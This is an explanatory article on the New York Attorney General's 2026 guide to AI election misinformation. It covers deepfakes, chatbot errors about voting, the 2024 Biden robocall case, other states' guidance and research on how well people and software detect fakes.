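# The New York Attorney General's 2026 guide to AI election misinformation

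## What the guide says and where it came from

On October 14, 2026, the office of New York Attorney General Letitia James released an updated guide to election misinformation made with artificial intelligence (AI). The office warns voters about fabricated images, recordings and videos, and about chatbots that give wrong answers to questions about voting. It published the first version in September 2024, two months before that year's presidential election. The update came out ten days before early voting (October 24 to November 1) and twenty days before Election Day (November 3). The guide is meant to help New Yorkers spot, avoid and report such material, according to Katz in *AG James releases updated guide on AI election misinformation* (2026).

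New Yorkers had a long ballot that fall, with races for Congress, statewide offices, the state legislature and many local offices. A new state law had moved many local races to even-numbered years to raise turnout, according to *Election 2026 Hits the Homestretch* (2026), a column from the New York Public Interest Research Group (NYPIRG), a nonprofit advocacy organization.

### The attorney general and the boards of elections

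A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who represents the state in court and enforces many of its laws. In New York, voters elect the attorney general. In *Making their case*, an article about the 2026 race published in the Long Island newspaper Newsday, Clukey (2026) called the office the state's top law enforcement role.

The New York State Board of Elections and the county boards, rather than the Attorney General's office, run elections and hold the authoritative information on who may vote and when, where and how. Voters can search under their own names on the state board's website to find a polling place, confirm their registration or check the status of a ballot.

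The attorney general's office has run an election hotline since November 2012, and in past elections it has handled hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York election hotline opens for early voting* (2026). Attorneys and staff answer the calls, help with mail ballots, registration problems and difficulties at polling places, and respond to complaints under the laws the office enforces, including the New York Voting Rights Act. The office has also gone to court over purges of the registration rolls and access to early voting. In April 2024 it secured up to $1.25 million from two people who had intimidated Black voters with robocalls, as Legal Newsline noted in *New York AG releases guide against AI-generated election misinformation* (2024).

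Throughout the guide, the office refers voters with questions to the boards of elections and asks voters with complaints to contact its own staff.

### The warnings and advice of 2026

The most detailed news account of the new version is FingerLakes1.com's *New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing* (2026). Much of the guide concerns deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, recordings or videos that seem to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. The office's examples include robocalls in a simulated voice, false voting instructions, and threats meant to keep people at home. The office adds that a forger can make a message look like an official government notice. In *Can AI help spread false voting info?*, a report for the Syracuse-area public radio station WAER, Bolt (2026) also warns that AI can help a message look or sound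 as if it came from an official person or source.

The office tells voters that a convincing video may not be authentic, because the better fakes may have no visible or audible flaws. AI detection software, which estimates whether AI made a file, is not always accurate. New York law requires a label on political communications that use realistic fabricated media, but the office cautions that fakes circulating online may not have one.

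Chatbots pose a separate problem because they can mislead voters without anyone intending to deceive them. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, uses a language model to answer questions in ordinary language. These models sometimes present false statements as fact, an error known as a hallucination. *New publication urges skeptical approach to election information produced by artificial intelligence* (Bullard, 2026) reports that James warned about both hallucinations and deepfakes. The office's examples are an answer that applies to a different city or state, a wrong deadline, and a voting requirement that does not exist. The tone of the answer gives no hint of the mistake, so a voter who acts on it without checking could go to the wrong poll site or miss a deadline.

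From these warnings the office draws a set of habits for voters:

- Do not rely on chatbots for answers about elections or voting.
- Be skeptical of election photos, videos and audio online, above all when the content is emotional, shocking or surprising.
- Do not share suspicious content before checking it against an official source.
- Confirm any voting instruction from an unofficial source with the state board or a county board of elections, and encourage others to do the same.
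- Tell the attorney general's office about false election claims, particularly any that get the time, place or method of voting wrong.

The Attorney General's office tells voters not to use chatbots for election information, rather than to ask a chatbot and then confirm the answer. NYPIRG repeated this advice in its column, but also wrote that chatbots could make it much easier for people to find what they need to choose a candidate.

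The guide's advice on checking goes beyond AI, since plenty of election misinformation does not involve it. The advice covers unexpected messages by social media, phone, email and text, as well as postcards and lawn signs. A voter who gets a text with a new address for a polling place, for example, can look up the polling place without working out whether a person or a program wrote the text.

That procedure works well for voting information and less well for claims about candidates. A county board can confirm an address or a deadline, but it has no record of whether a candidate spoke the words in a recording. In 2024 the office had suggested a test that suits claims about candidates, which was to check whether established news outlets had reported the same thing.

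A voter who finds a suspicious voting-related image, recording or video without the required label can file a complaint with the attorney general's office. The online complaint form was open at all times during the 2026 election. The hotline was open from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. through early voting and from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. on Election Day, the same hours as the polls.

### The first guide and the letter to technology companies

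Deepfakes and false chatbot claims had already targeted New York politicians by the time the office wrote its first guide. In January 2024 Keith Wright, the chair of the Manhattan Democratic Party, had to respond to a deepfake audio recording in which he seemed to make rude remarks about a member of the State Assembly. In April a deepfake showed another Assembly member, Alex Bores, in a prison jumpsuit. The same month reporters found that Meta's chatbot was falsely claiming that several state lawmakers had been accused of sexual misconduct. City & State's *State AG warns of AI-driven election misinformation* (2024) recounted all three episodes, none of which concerned voting information. The best-known case involving voting information was in New Hampshire, where a robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice urged people in January 2024 to skip the state's primary and "save" their vote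 for November.

In August 2024, the month before the guide appeared, James wrote to ten social media and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. ABC News obtained the letter and described it in Good Morning America's *New York AG Letitia James warns tech giants against allowing election-related misinformation* (2024). James argued that generative AI had greatly weakened the barriers to making deceptive content. She asked the companies for written answers about their policies and practices, and for a meeting with their representatives. She cited no legal duty to reply, although ABC News noted that any such request from a state attorney general implies possible enforcement. Most of the ten companies had already signed a voluntary pact on AI and elections, which set out ways to detect and label deceptive content but did not commit them to ban or remove deepfakes.

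The office also produced a report and held a symposium on the subject that August, according to NY State of Politics (2024). It released the guide, *Protecting New York Voters from AI-Generated Election Misinformation*, in September. In an accompanying open letter, James wrote that people want to trust their eyes and ears but should watch for false information about voting.

The first version contained most of the advice in the 2026 guide. It told voters to consult the state and local boards of elections, avoid chatbots for election questions, be suspicious of sensational content and not share what they had not verified. It also told them to report suspected deepfakes to the social media platform and misleading election information to the attorney general. Newsday (2024) gave Google's AI overview, the machine-written summary that can appear above ordinary search results, as an example of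 what the office meant by a chatbot. People can receive such a summary without choosing to consult a chatbot.

### The chatbot tests of November 2024

On November 1, 2024, during early voting and four days before the presidential election, the Attorney General's office issued a consumer alert about chatbots. Its staff had asked several chatbots sample questions about voting and found that the answers were frequently inaccurate. Long Island Life & Politics' *AG Warns Voters of Using AI Chatbots for Election Information* covers the alert at length, including two kinds of error.

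Some chatbots gave the wrong deadline for registering to vote, which could have led people to think it was too late to register when there was still time.

The other error concerned early voting in Kings County (Brooklyn). A chatbot said that a voter there could use any early voting site in the county. That is generally the rule in New York State outside New York City, but each voter in the city has an assigned site based on their address. A Brooklyn voter would have had little reason to doubt the answer, since friends or relatives upstate could truthfully have said the same.

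The deadline error is arguably the worse of the two. A voter who goes to the wrong site can still ask the election workers there where to go, but one who believes registration has closed has no reason to ask anyone, so nobody learns of the mistake.

The office published very little about how it ran the tests. It did not name the chatbots or say how many questions its staff asked, and the early voting question is the only one it described. It also did not say what share of the answers were wrong, or whether the chatbots searched the web for current pages before answering or relied only on what they learned in training. The alert is therefore good evidence that chatbots in late 2024 made errors that could cause a New Yorker to lose a vote. It can't be used to estimate how often they made them, because "frequently" could describe a fifth of the answers or most of them. The same test also can't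 be rerun on newer chatbots to see whether they have improved. Later studies published error rates, which differ widely.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, told CNBC that it agreed with James that voters should consult official channels, and that Claude was not trained often enough to provide real-time information about specific elections. OpenAI announced that from November 5, people who asked ChatGPT about election results would see a message pointing them to news agencies or to their state or local election board. Both statements appear in NBC Miami's *AI chatbots aren't reliable for voting information, government officials warn* (2024), which carried the CNBC report. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who headed the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that had tested chatbots itself that summer, agreed with the office and told CNBC that voters "categorically should not" turn to chatbots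 for information about voting.

Besides its own test results, the office had calls from voters, according to Newsday's article on the alert. Newsday did not report how many voters had called or whether any of them had missed a chance to vote.

### What changed between the two versions

In 2024 the office suggested that voters check suspicious pictures and videos for unnatural appearances and movements, and for odd lighting or sound. The main change in 2026 is a warning that more sophisticated fakes may not show these signs. The older advice can still expose a clumsy fake, but the danger is that a voter who finds nothing wrong with a video will decide it must be real.

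James's office revised the guide because the fakes had improved. It said in October 2026 that fabricated content had become harder to recognize, and *Voter vigilance key as AI election misinformation gets more realistic* (Ashley, 2026) reported that AI-made election content was growing more realistic and more common before the midterms, in New York and across the country. With the clues gone or unreliable, voters have to check the claim rather than examine the file. The guide's stated purpose still includes helping voters "spot" misinformation, but that now has to mean something closer to knowing when to be suspicious.

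According to Legal Newsline's list of the 2024 advice, the office was already warning voters then that tools for detecting AI-generated content are not always accurate. Voters who distrusted detectors in 2024 could at least look for flaws instead. In 2026 the office no longer treats that as dependable either, which makes the warning about detectors more serious.

The rule on chatbots stayed the same, but the examples became more concrete. The wrong deadlines and places that the office described in 2026 closely resemble the errors it had found in its own tests two years earlier. FingerLakes1.com did not report any new tests behind these examples, so they show what kind of mistake the office had in mind but reveal little about how chatbots performed in 2026.

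### Guides from other states

New York was one of several states whose attorneys general issued such advice in the fall of 2024. The Illinois guide, released on September 25, overlaps heavily with New York's. It tells voters to consult the state and local boards of elections, to verify information they receive by phone or text, and to avoid relying on chatbots or the AI built into search engines. It explains that chatbots gather material from many online sources and take in the errors those sources contain.

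In places, Illinois went further than New York did that year. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Issues Free Guide to Protect Voters* (2024) advises voters not to rely on detectors, or on labels that identify content as AI-made, because creators often ignore the rules that require such labels. The office also asked people not to "like" or react to unverified posts, because even that can spread them to more people. For a doubtful claim about a candidate, it suggested checking whether legitimate news outlets had reported it or whether the supposed source had shared it. It directed reports of false polling times or places to the State Board of Elections, whereas New York's office collects such reports itself.

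New Jersey issued its guidance on October 2, 2024. The New Jersey Attorney General's *As 2024 Presidential Election Approaches, Lt. Governor Way and Attorney General Platkin* (2024) describes it as advice on how to recognize political deepfakes, how to avoid spreading them and where to report them. The announcement does not mention chatbots. The attorney general and the secretary of state, who is New Jersey's chief election official, issued the guidance jointly, while New York's guide came from the attorney general's office.

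Arizona's attorney general followed in the same month with a guide of nearly the same title as New York's, *Protecting Arizona Voters From AI-Generated Election Misinformation* (2024). Colorado's attorney general warned voters about deepfakes and pointed to a new state law on disclosing them, ConsumerAffairs reported in *Chatbots not the best source of election information*. Before the June 2026 primary, California's attorney general issued a consumer alert on election misinformation that named AI tools as one of many channels, along with mass mailings, text messages and broadcasts.

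### James's candidacy and the reception of the guide

James was a candidate in the election the guide covered. She first won the office in 2018 and was seeking a third term against Saritha Komatireddy, a Republican and former federal prosecutor. James won, as WAMC reported in *New York Attorney General James wins reelection to third term* (2026). Issuing a public warning under her own name less than three weeks before the election gave her some publicity, whatever her reasons. But little in the guide would favor one candidate over another. Its main instruction is to check voting information with the boards of elections, and James had given much the same advice in 2024, when her office was not on the ballot.

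No published criticism of the guide has come to light, including from the side of the attorney general's opponent. Responses to the first version, in 2024, were friendly or neutral. Jim Scheuerman, the Democratic commissioner of the Nassau County Board of Elections, applauded it and asked voters to report suspicious messages about their voting status to their local board as well. Jay Jacobs, who chaired the state Democratic Committee, considered deepfakes a greater threat in that election than before. Jessie Garcia, the Republican chairman in Suffolk County, called misinformation a constant concern, whether it came from AI, phishing or candidates' mailers, and said the party reminded its volunteers to watch for it.

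NYPIRG passed the 2026 recommendations on to its readers with approval. It pointed out that a casual viewer can miss the warning label the law requires on a manipulated message. It also saw little evidence that the major technology companies were doing enough to stop deceptive uses of their products, and concluded that voters would have to protect themselves.

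## What counts as AI election misinformation

Misinformation usually means any false information, whether or not the people spreading it know it is false. Disinformation is the narrower term for falsehoods that someone spreads on purpose. The guide needs the broader term because it covers both forged recordings and chatbots that get a date wrong. "AI election misinformation" therefore includes events that have little in common, harm different people, and may need different remedies.

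### Voting information and claims about candidates

False voting information harms the voter who believes it. Someone who turns up a day late loses their vote, whichever candidate they preferred. Election officials can correct false voting information quickly once they hear of it. American law also gives states more room to restrict it than most other political falsehoods. In Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky (2018), the US Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

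A false claim about a candidate harms the candidate and any voters who base their choice on it, but it doesn't prevent anyone from voting. The candidate has every reason to answer it, often with a staff and an advertising budget, and reporters can investigate it. But a text message that sends a few thousand people to the wrong polling place goes unchallenged until a recipient tells an official.

Many falsehoods fit neither description because they concern how officials ran the election. On November 3, 2026, a social media post claimed that the FBI had seized 20,000 fraudulent ballots in Houston, all marked for Democrats. Users reposted it almost 10,000 times, according to 央视新闻's *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster on midterm rumors. The FBI told an American reporter that it had carried out no such raid. A rumor like this damages confidence in the result without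 misdirecting voters or naming a candidate. An election office can deny it, but the people most likely to believe it probably distrust the office too.

### Deception and honest error

A voter who misses a deadline because someone gave them the wrong date is harmed whether or not that person meant to mislead them, but intent affects the remedy. Fines and prosecutions require someone to blame and often proof of intent. For a mistake, the useful response is to correct it and fix whatever caused it.

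Another rumor from the same Chinese report began with an error of this kind. A post said that a Texas man who had died 16 years earlier was still registered to vote in Harris County, and cited a text message reminding him to vote as proof. Fact-checkers found a living voter in his forties with the same name in the county. A private reminder service had sent his message to the wrong phone. The recipient could have sincerely believed it was evidence of fraud.

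Many of the people who share a forger's story believe it, so a lie can also spread as an honest mistake. The guide's advice to check before sharing is useful to these people, but it will not stop the forger.

### Content made by AI and content spread with its help

The most familiar use of AI in election misinformation is to fabricate evidence, such as a recording in a cloned voice. AI can also support a falsehood, for example by translating it or inventing people to vouch for it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. The operatives were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

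Editors can guard against such stories by checking that a contributor exists, and AI companies can close the accounts of people running these schemes. Deepfake detection software and laws requiring labels on realistic video would not help, because readers have no suspicious image or voice to examine.

Asking whether AI made something can even be misleading. The three pictures in the Houston post seem to have been ordinary photographs from other places. The FBI vehicle bore the name of the bureau's Atlanta office, and the ballots came from San Francisco. A perfect AI detector would have found that the photographs were not AI-generated, and a voter might then have been more likely to believe the story.

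AI-made content can also contain true statements. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, ran an ad with an AI-made version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for US Senate in Texas. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the figure recited social media posts Talarico had written years before and murmured "So true" between them. A fact-checker could confirm that the posts were real, but a viewer might still conclude that Talarico had recently repeated them on camera with approval. A clear label would address that mistake, but the ad's "AI-generated" label was in small type in the lower right-hand corner.

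### Deception and satire

Other ads about Talarico were closer to mockery. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six of them over several days. PolitiFact reported that in one, an AI-generated Talarico talks about reckoning with his whiteness while a woman hurries three children past him and warns them not to make eye contact.

Satire of this sort deceives nobody as long as the audience recognizes it, but a joke can lose its context when people repost it. The account that started the Houston rumor described itself as a comedy account and gave April Fools' Day as its birthday. People who saw the post in their feeds would have seen neither detail unless they opened the profile. Whether the post counts as deception depends on whether it is judged by what the author intended or by what readers believed.

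A ban on fabricated political content would also cover parody, which the First Amendment protects. Labels are a milder remedy and place little burden on honest satirists. Campaigns can mix parody with disinformation, however. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, described an AI video from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, as a combination of mockery, political attack and disinformation.

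### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The message used one of his catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told Democrats to save their vote for November. Prosecutors later argued that this suggested people who voted in the primary could not vote in the general election, when in fact they can vote in both. The caller ID showed the number of a prominent New Hampshire political operative who had nothing to do with the scheme.

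Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted organizing the calls. He wrote the script, hired an acquaintance to clone the voice, chose the number recipients would see and directed another company to send the calls to Lingo Telecom, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024) noted that the acquaintance was a magician. Kramer paid him $150.

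The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the telephone network, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) rests on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids callers to display a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. The violation was the false number, though the content of the message helped show intent to harm. The law would not have applied if Kramer had posted the same recording on social media. WBUR (2024) reported that Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought.

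New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, initially on 26 charges, according to the Free Speech Project at Georgetown University. He stood trial for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. On June 13, 2025, a Belknap County jury acquitted him on every count, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

Kramer had testified that he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. He also argued that the primary was not a real election. The national Democratic Party had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the calendar, and Biden had not put his name on the ballot, although he won as a write-in. The jury gave no reasons, so it is unclear which argument persuaded it.

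Under the distinctions above, this should have been an easy case. Kramer used AI to make a misleading message about voting, and he intended people to hear it as Biden's. His stated motive would not have mattered to a Democrat who stayed home because of the call. But the federal penalty depended on a rule about phone numbers, and he was not convicted of any state election crime.

### The Wohl and Burkman robocalls

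In the summer of 2020, two conservative political operatives, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, used a robocall recorded without AI to try to keep people from voting by mail. They aimed the call at Black neighborhoods and sent it to about 85,000 phone numbers around the country, including about 5,500 that belonged to New Yorkers. A speaker who introduced herself as Tamika Taylor warned that voting by mail would put people's personal details in a public database. She said the police would use it to find people with old warrants and credit card companies would use it to collect debts.

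The nonprofit National Coalition on Black Civic Participation and several voters sued them in federal court in New York, and James joined the case in 2021. In March 2023 the judge found both men liable under federal and state civil rights laws, including the Voting Rights Act's ban on voter intimidation. The settlement of up to $1.25 million followed a year later. The FCC separately fined them $5.1 million for sending recorded calls to mobile phones without the owners' consent. Both also pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in Ohio.

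The 2020 calls were at least as harmful in design as the New Hampshire one. They singled out voters by race and threatened them with arrest and debt collection, using only a human voice. Kramer used AI to give his call the authority of a president's voice, which would otherwise have taken a skilled impressionist. His call was the same kind of act, though AI made the deception cheaper and perhaps more persuasive.

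James's office won its case without having to show how the recording was made. The civil rights laws it relied on apply based on a message's effect on voters, so they would also cover a threat in a synthetic voice. The guide's warning about threats meant to keep people at home closely fits the 2020 calls, even though the guide is about AI.

### A wrong deadline with no deceiver

In January 2024, the same month as the Biden robocall, election officials and AI researchers met at Columbia University to test five language models with questions about voting. Nevada has allowed people to register on Election Day since 2019, but according to Burke (2024), in *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’*, four of the five models answered that registration would close weeks earlier. Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state, who took part, said the wrong answers scared him.

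A Nevadan who believed one of those answers could have lost their vote, just like someone who believed a false robocall. But a prosecutor would find no one who intended to mislead voters, and rules about caller ID or unwanted calls do not apply when the voter asks the question. Platforms also have no post to remove, because the program writes a new answer each time, usually for one person.

The company that makes the chatbot is in a better position to help because it can change the product for every user at once, so that questions about deadlines lead to an official page. Robocallers, by contrast, have to be found one at a time. Anthropic told Burke that it was planning a measure to provide accurate voting information.

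Someone could also publish false election pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. The voter would then receive a deliberate lie from a program that repeated it by mistake, so no one can tell from a wrong answer alone whether anyone intended it.

### How common each kind was in 2026

Many political ads in 2026 were made with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks campaign advertising, had found 33 by May, with about $20 million spent on them. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 by September 4, with spending of just under $80 million. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that campaigns had spent $137 million by late October. After the election, Deck (2026) reported a figure of $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026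 midterms*, more than 3,000 times the amount for 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads in Deck's count.

These figures measure the use of AI in advertising, not deception. Wesleyan's researchers included ads that AI had only enhanced. They found ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for telltale visuals, and they say they missed some. These methods would tend to miss the most convincing ads, since an ad with no disclaimer and no visible flaw is hard to spot. Of the ads they identified, 69% had no disclaimer. The comparison with 2024 implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in that cycle, so part of the increase may come from closer tracking.

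The ads do not seem to have changed many results. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, an NPR report, Javaid (2026) noted that Talarico won his race despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. That is suggestive at best, because Republicans lost up and down the ballot in 2026, and an ad can reduce a candidate's vote without changing who wins.

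Most of the false claims about candidates that drew fact-checkers' attention were of a familiar sort, such as misstating an opponent's position, which a campaign can do without AI. *Common Themes in the 2026 Midterms* (Robertson, Farley and Cuno-Booth, 2026), a FactCheck.org review, covered distortions on a range of issues in the closest congressional races and found, for example, that Republicans had misrepresented Democrats' positions on surgery for transgender children. More than 260 ads included the words "sex change", and such ads cost $91.5 million in federal Senate races alone, according to Newsroom America's *FactCheck.org Identifies Common Themes in 2026 Midterm Messaging* (2026). A few came from Democrats defending themselves. The Senate spending on this one theme was about half of the national total for AI-made ads.

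Rumors about how officials were running the election also spread widely. The best-known one in New York began when a ballot scanner malfunctioned in Westchester County on Election Day, and people online claimed without evidence that Democrats or their allies had arranged it to suppress Republican votes. There was no sign that anyone had caused the malfunction deliberately, according to the Associated Press' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026). Equipment problems in Florida led to similar claims. Voters who heard such a rumor needed facts about the machine and the polling place, and advice about spotting AI would not have helped them.

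NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, keeps a broader count in its *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker*. By October 26 it had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms. But the tracker does not attribute all of them to AI, as EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) pointed out, so it can't be used to measure how much of the problem was due to AI.

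No 2026 counterpart to the New Hampshire robocall has become widely known. In *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*, DiMolfetta (2026) writes that an election security center reported only limited threats on Election Day. This is reassuring about large, public attacks, which officials and reporters would probably have noticed, but it is weaker evidence about small ones. A false instruction can reach a few hundred people by phone or text without being visible to researchers, and a report issued on Election Day can't cover anything that surfaces later.

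Fewer institutions may also have been able to notice. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that sources, three weeks before the vote, described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. The Iranian scheme came to light because the operatives had used OpenAI's product. If they had run a freely available model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no record of it.

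Complaints to the Attorney General's office would be a more local measure with a similar weakness. They would miss deceptions that voters never discover and might include genuine recordings that voters wrongly suspect are fake.

Chatbot errors are the hardest kind to count, and they may be the most common source of false voting information involving AI. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) report that only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, but that is still more than 20 million people. They also describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who found that chatbots' answers to practical questions about voting were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time.

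If a quarter of those 20 million people had each asked one question about how to vote, and one answer in twenty had been wrong, they would have received about 250,000 wrong answers. The quarter is a guess, and many of the errors would have done no harm, because the voter checked or the mistake was trivial. The New Hampshire robocall, which reached thousands of people, led to a federal fine and a criminal trial, but a much larger number of chatbot errors could be seen only by the voters who received them.

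## Whether voters or software can recognize a deepfake

Research supports the guide's warnings about polished fakes and unreliable detectors, but results vary considerably with the material. People judge some kinds of pictures well but do little better than chance with others, and in a recent experiment with voices they did worse than chance.

### How the tools make images, voices and video

A generative AI program runs a user's input through a model that has learned patterns from large amounts of data, according to Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*. For a picture, the input is usually a written description.

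Many image generators use a method called diffusion. Developers train the model by adding random noise to pictures and having it remove the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's description, until a clean image remains. Other generators build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. A forger can also upload a real photograph and ask for one change, which leaves most of the picture genuine.

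Cloning a voice requires a recording of the target, and some current tools need only a few seconds. The software reduces the recording to a set of numbers that describe the voice, such as its pitch, timbre and accent. A speech model then generates speech from the forger's script in a voice that matches those numbers. The model is already trained on many other speakers, so the recording only has to supply what is particular to the target. Some tools instead start from the forger's own speech, keeping the timing and emotion but replacing the voice. The fake Biden recording of January 2024 reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University.

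A forger can fake a video by putting the target's face on another person's body, frame by frame. Another method takes a real video of the target and redraws only the mouth to match new speech, usually in a cloned voice. The newest tools generate a whole clip, including sound, from a description or a single photograph. They produce the frames together rather than one by one, which keeps faces and objects consistent as they move. The redrawn mouth is arguably the hardest of the three to spot by eye, because the rest of the video is real.

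### Why the old signs faded

The familiar signs of a deepfake came from specific weaknesses in the early tools. Image generators drew hands badly because hands take many positions and fill only a small part of most pictures. People in early face-swap videos rarely blinked because forgers trained the software on photographs, most of which show people with their eyes open. Synthetic speech sounded flat partly because the models had learned from people reading aloud in an even tone. Developers reduced these faults with larger models and better training data. Lighting has improved too, but generators imitate how light usually looks and do not calculate where it would fall. A careful analyst may still find a shadow pointing the wrong way, though few people would notice it on a phone screen.

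Garbled lettering lasted longer as a sign of a fake. Lawrence Norden, who oversees the Brennan Center's work on elections, said in an August 2026 interview that text might have given a fake away a couple of years earlier but had become "super convincing" in the documents his team generated (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). Two months later, however, Meta's image tool still garbled some of the text in a fake executive order.

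A forger can also generate 20 versions of a picture and post the one with normal hands, so voters see fewer flaws than the tool typically produces.

### Experiments with pictures

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked people to sort 20 pictures in an online test into real and AI-made. The fakes came from the image generator Midjourney and the real pictures from a large public collection of web images. Across 233 sessions, the 165 participants got 54% right, compared with 50% for guessing. They took about seven seconds per picture, and those who repeated the test improved only a little. Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases, so the result applies to good fakes, which a competent forger would also use, rather than typical ones.

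A larger experiment with portraits had a very different result. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes the experiment, in which participants saw one face at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-made. The fakes came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, two of the leading systems when the researchers prepared the test. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalyzed the answers of 1,667 participants, who each judged 20 portraits. The participants correctly identified 84.7% of the AI portraits and 85.7% of the real ones. They did better on Imagen's faces (88.9%) than on ChatGPT's (80.4%).

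The choice of pictures probably explains much of the gap between 54% and 85%. Between 60 and 70% of the portrait participants said they looked for a painting-like appearance, and a similar share looked at texture, so the two generators may have had a recognizable style. The participants were also young adults, who have probably seen more AI pictures than most voters. Neither generator was among the newest by the fall of 2026. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment with landscapes, buildings and interiors in which detection rates fell substantially for pictures from more advanced models. The 85% figure is therefore probably too high for the fakes of the 2026 campaign.

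Most of the remaining studies are less encouraging. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 of them, some of which used text rather than pictures. In 17 studies with a total of 2,285 participants, the researchers were not confident that people could do better than chance. A smaller group of studies, with 336 participants, was inconclusive, with accuracy between 54% and 78%. But many of these studies were small, and the portrait experiment alone had almost three-quarters as many participants as the 17 studies combined.

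Confidence is a weak guide to accuracy. In the portrait experiment, people who felt surer of their answers tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.38, where 1 would be perfect. Earlier researchers found that people judged certain AI-generated faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than they did real faces.

Training may help somewhat. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of three kinds of training, all of which improved people's accuracy. The fakes used came from StyleGAN, a face generator several years old, and someone who has learned to spot its flaws may not recognize those of a newer program. The paper itself studies a Reddit forum where members examine doubtful pictures together, and it presents such groups as more promising than individuals working alone.

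Participants in all of these experiments knew that some of the material was fake and were looking for it, whereas a voter scrolling through a feed usually is not looking for fakes. But a voter can see who posted a picture and check whether any news outlet has reported the event, and most of the experiments remove that context. They measure what people can tell from appearance alone, so they are a fair test of the office's warning but not of how often voters are fooled.

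### Experiments with voices and video

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested whether people could recognize AI voices in 16 recordings of scam phone calls, some by people and some by AI. Participants classified an average of 6 correctly (37.5%), fewer than the 8 expected from guessing. Scores ranged from 2 to 14. People who had received education about phishing, the use of fake messages to steal information, got an average of 9.6 wrong. Participants relied on emotion and manner of speaking, which current voice tools reproduce well.

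The researchers also calculated a standard measure of how well listeners could separate the two kinds of voice. It was about zero, which means the listeners could not tell them apart. That would be more consistent with guessing than with a score well below chance, so the 37.5% may partly reflect the choice of recordings.

These callers were strangers, whereas a voter who hears a fake governor or president can compare the voice with one they know. Familiarity might help them detect a poor clone, but it could equally make a good one more persuasive. Telephone lines also cut off the highest and lowest frequencies, which removes some traces of synthesis.

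The evidence on video is older. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* summarizes a 2021 study in which people could not reliably detect deepfake videos, and neither raising their awareness nor offering them money improved their performance. A 2022 study found that people recognized genuine videos more accurately than deepfakes because they tended to answer "real". Both studies predate tools that generate picture and sound together. Viewers are unlikely to do better with current video unless they have learned a great deal since, but this is an inference.

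### How detectors work and why they fail

A detector is usually a program trained on large numbers of real and fake files to tell them apart. It looks for patterns that people do not notice, such as regularities in the fine grain of an image, faint edges around a swapped face, or a mismatch between the lips and the sound. It gives each file a score, and whoever runs it sets the threshold above which it flags a file as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files.

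Software trained to detect deepfakes works well on fakes that resemble its training examples. A new generator leaves different traces, which the detector may not have been trained to recognize. Social media platforms also compress uploaded files, which discards the fine detail where many traces are found. Screenshots and re-recordings lose this detail too. A forger can also run a file through a public detector and keep adjusting it until it passes.

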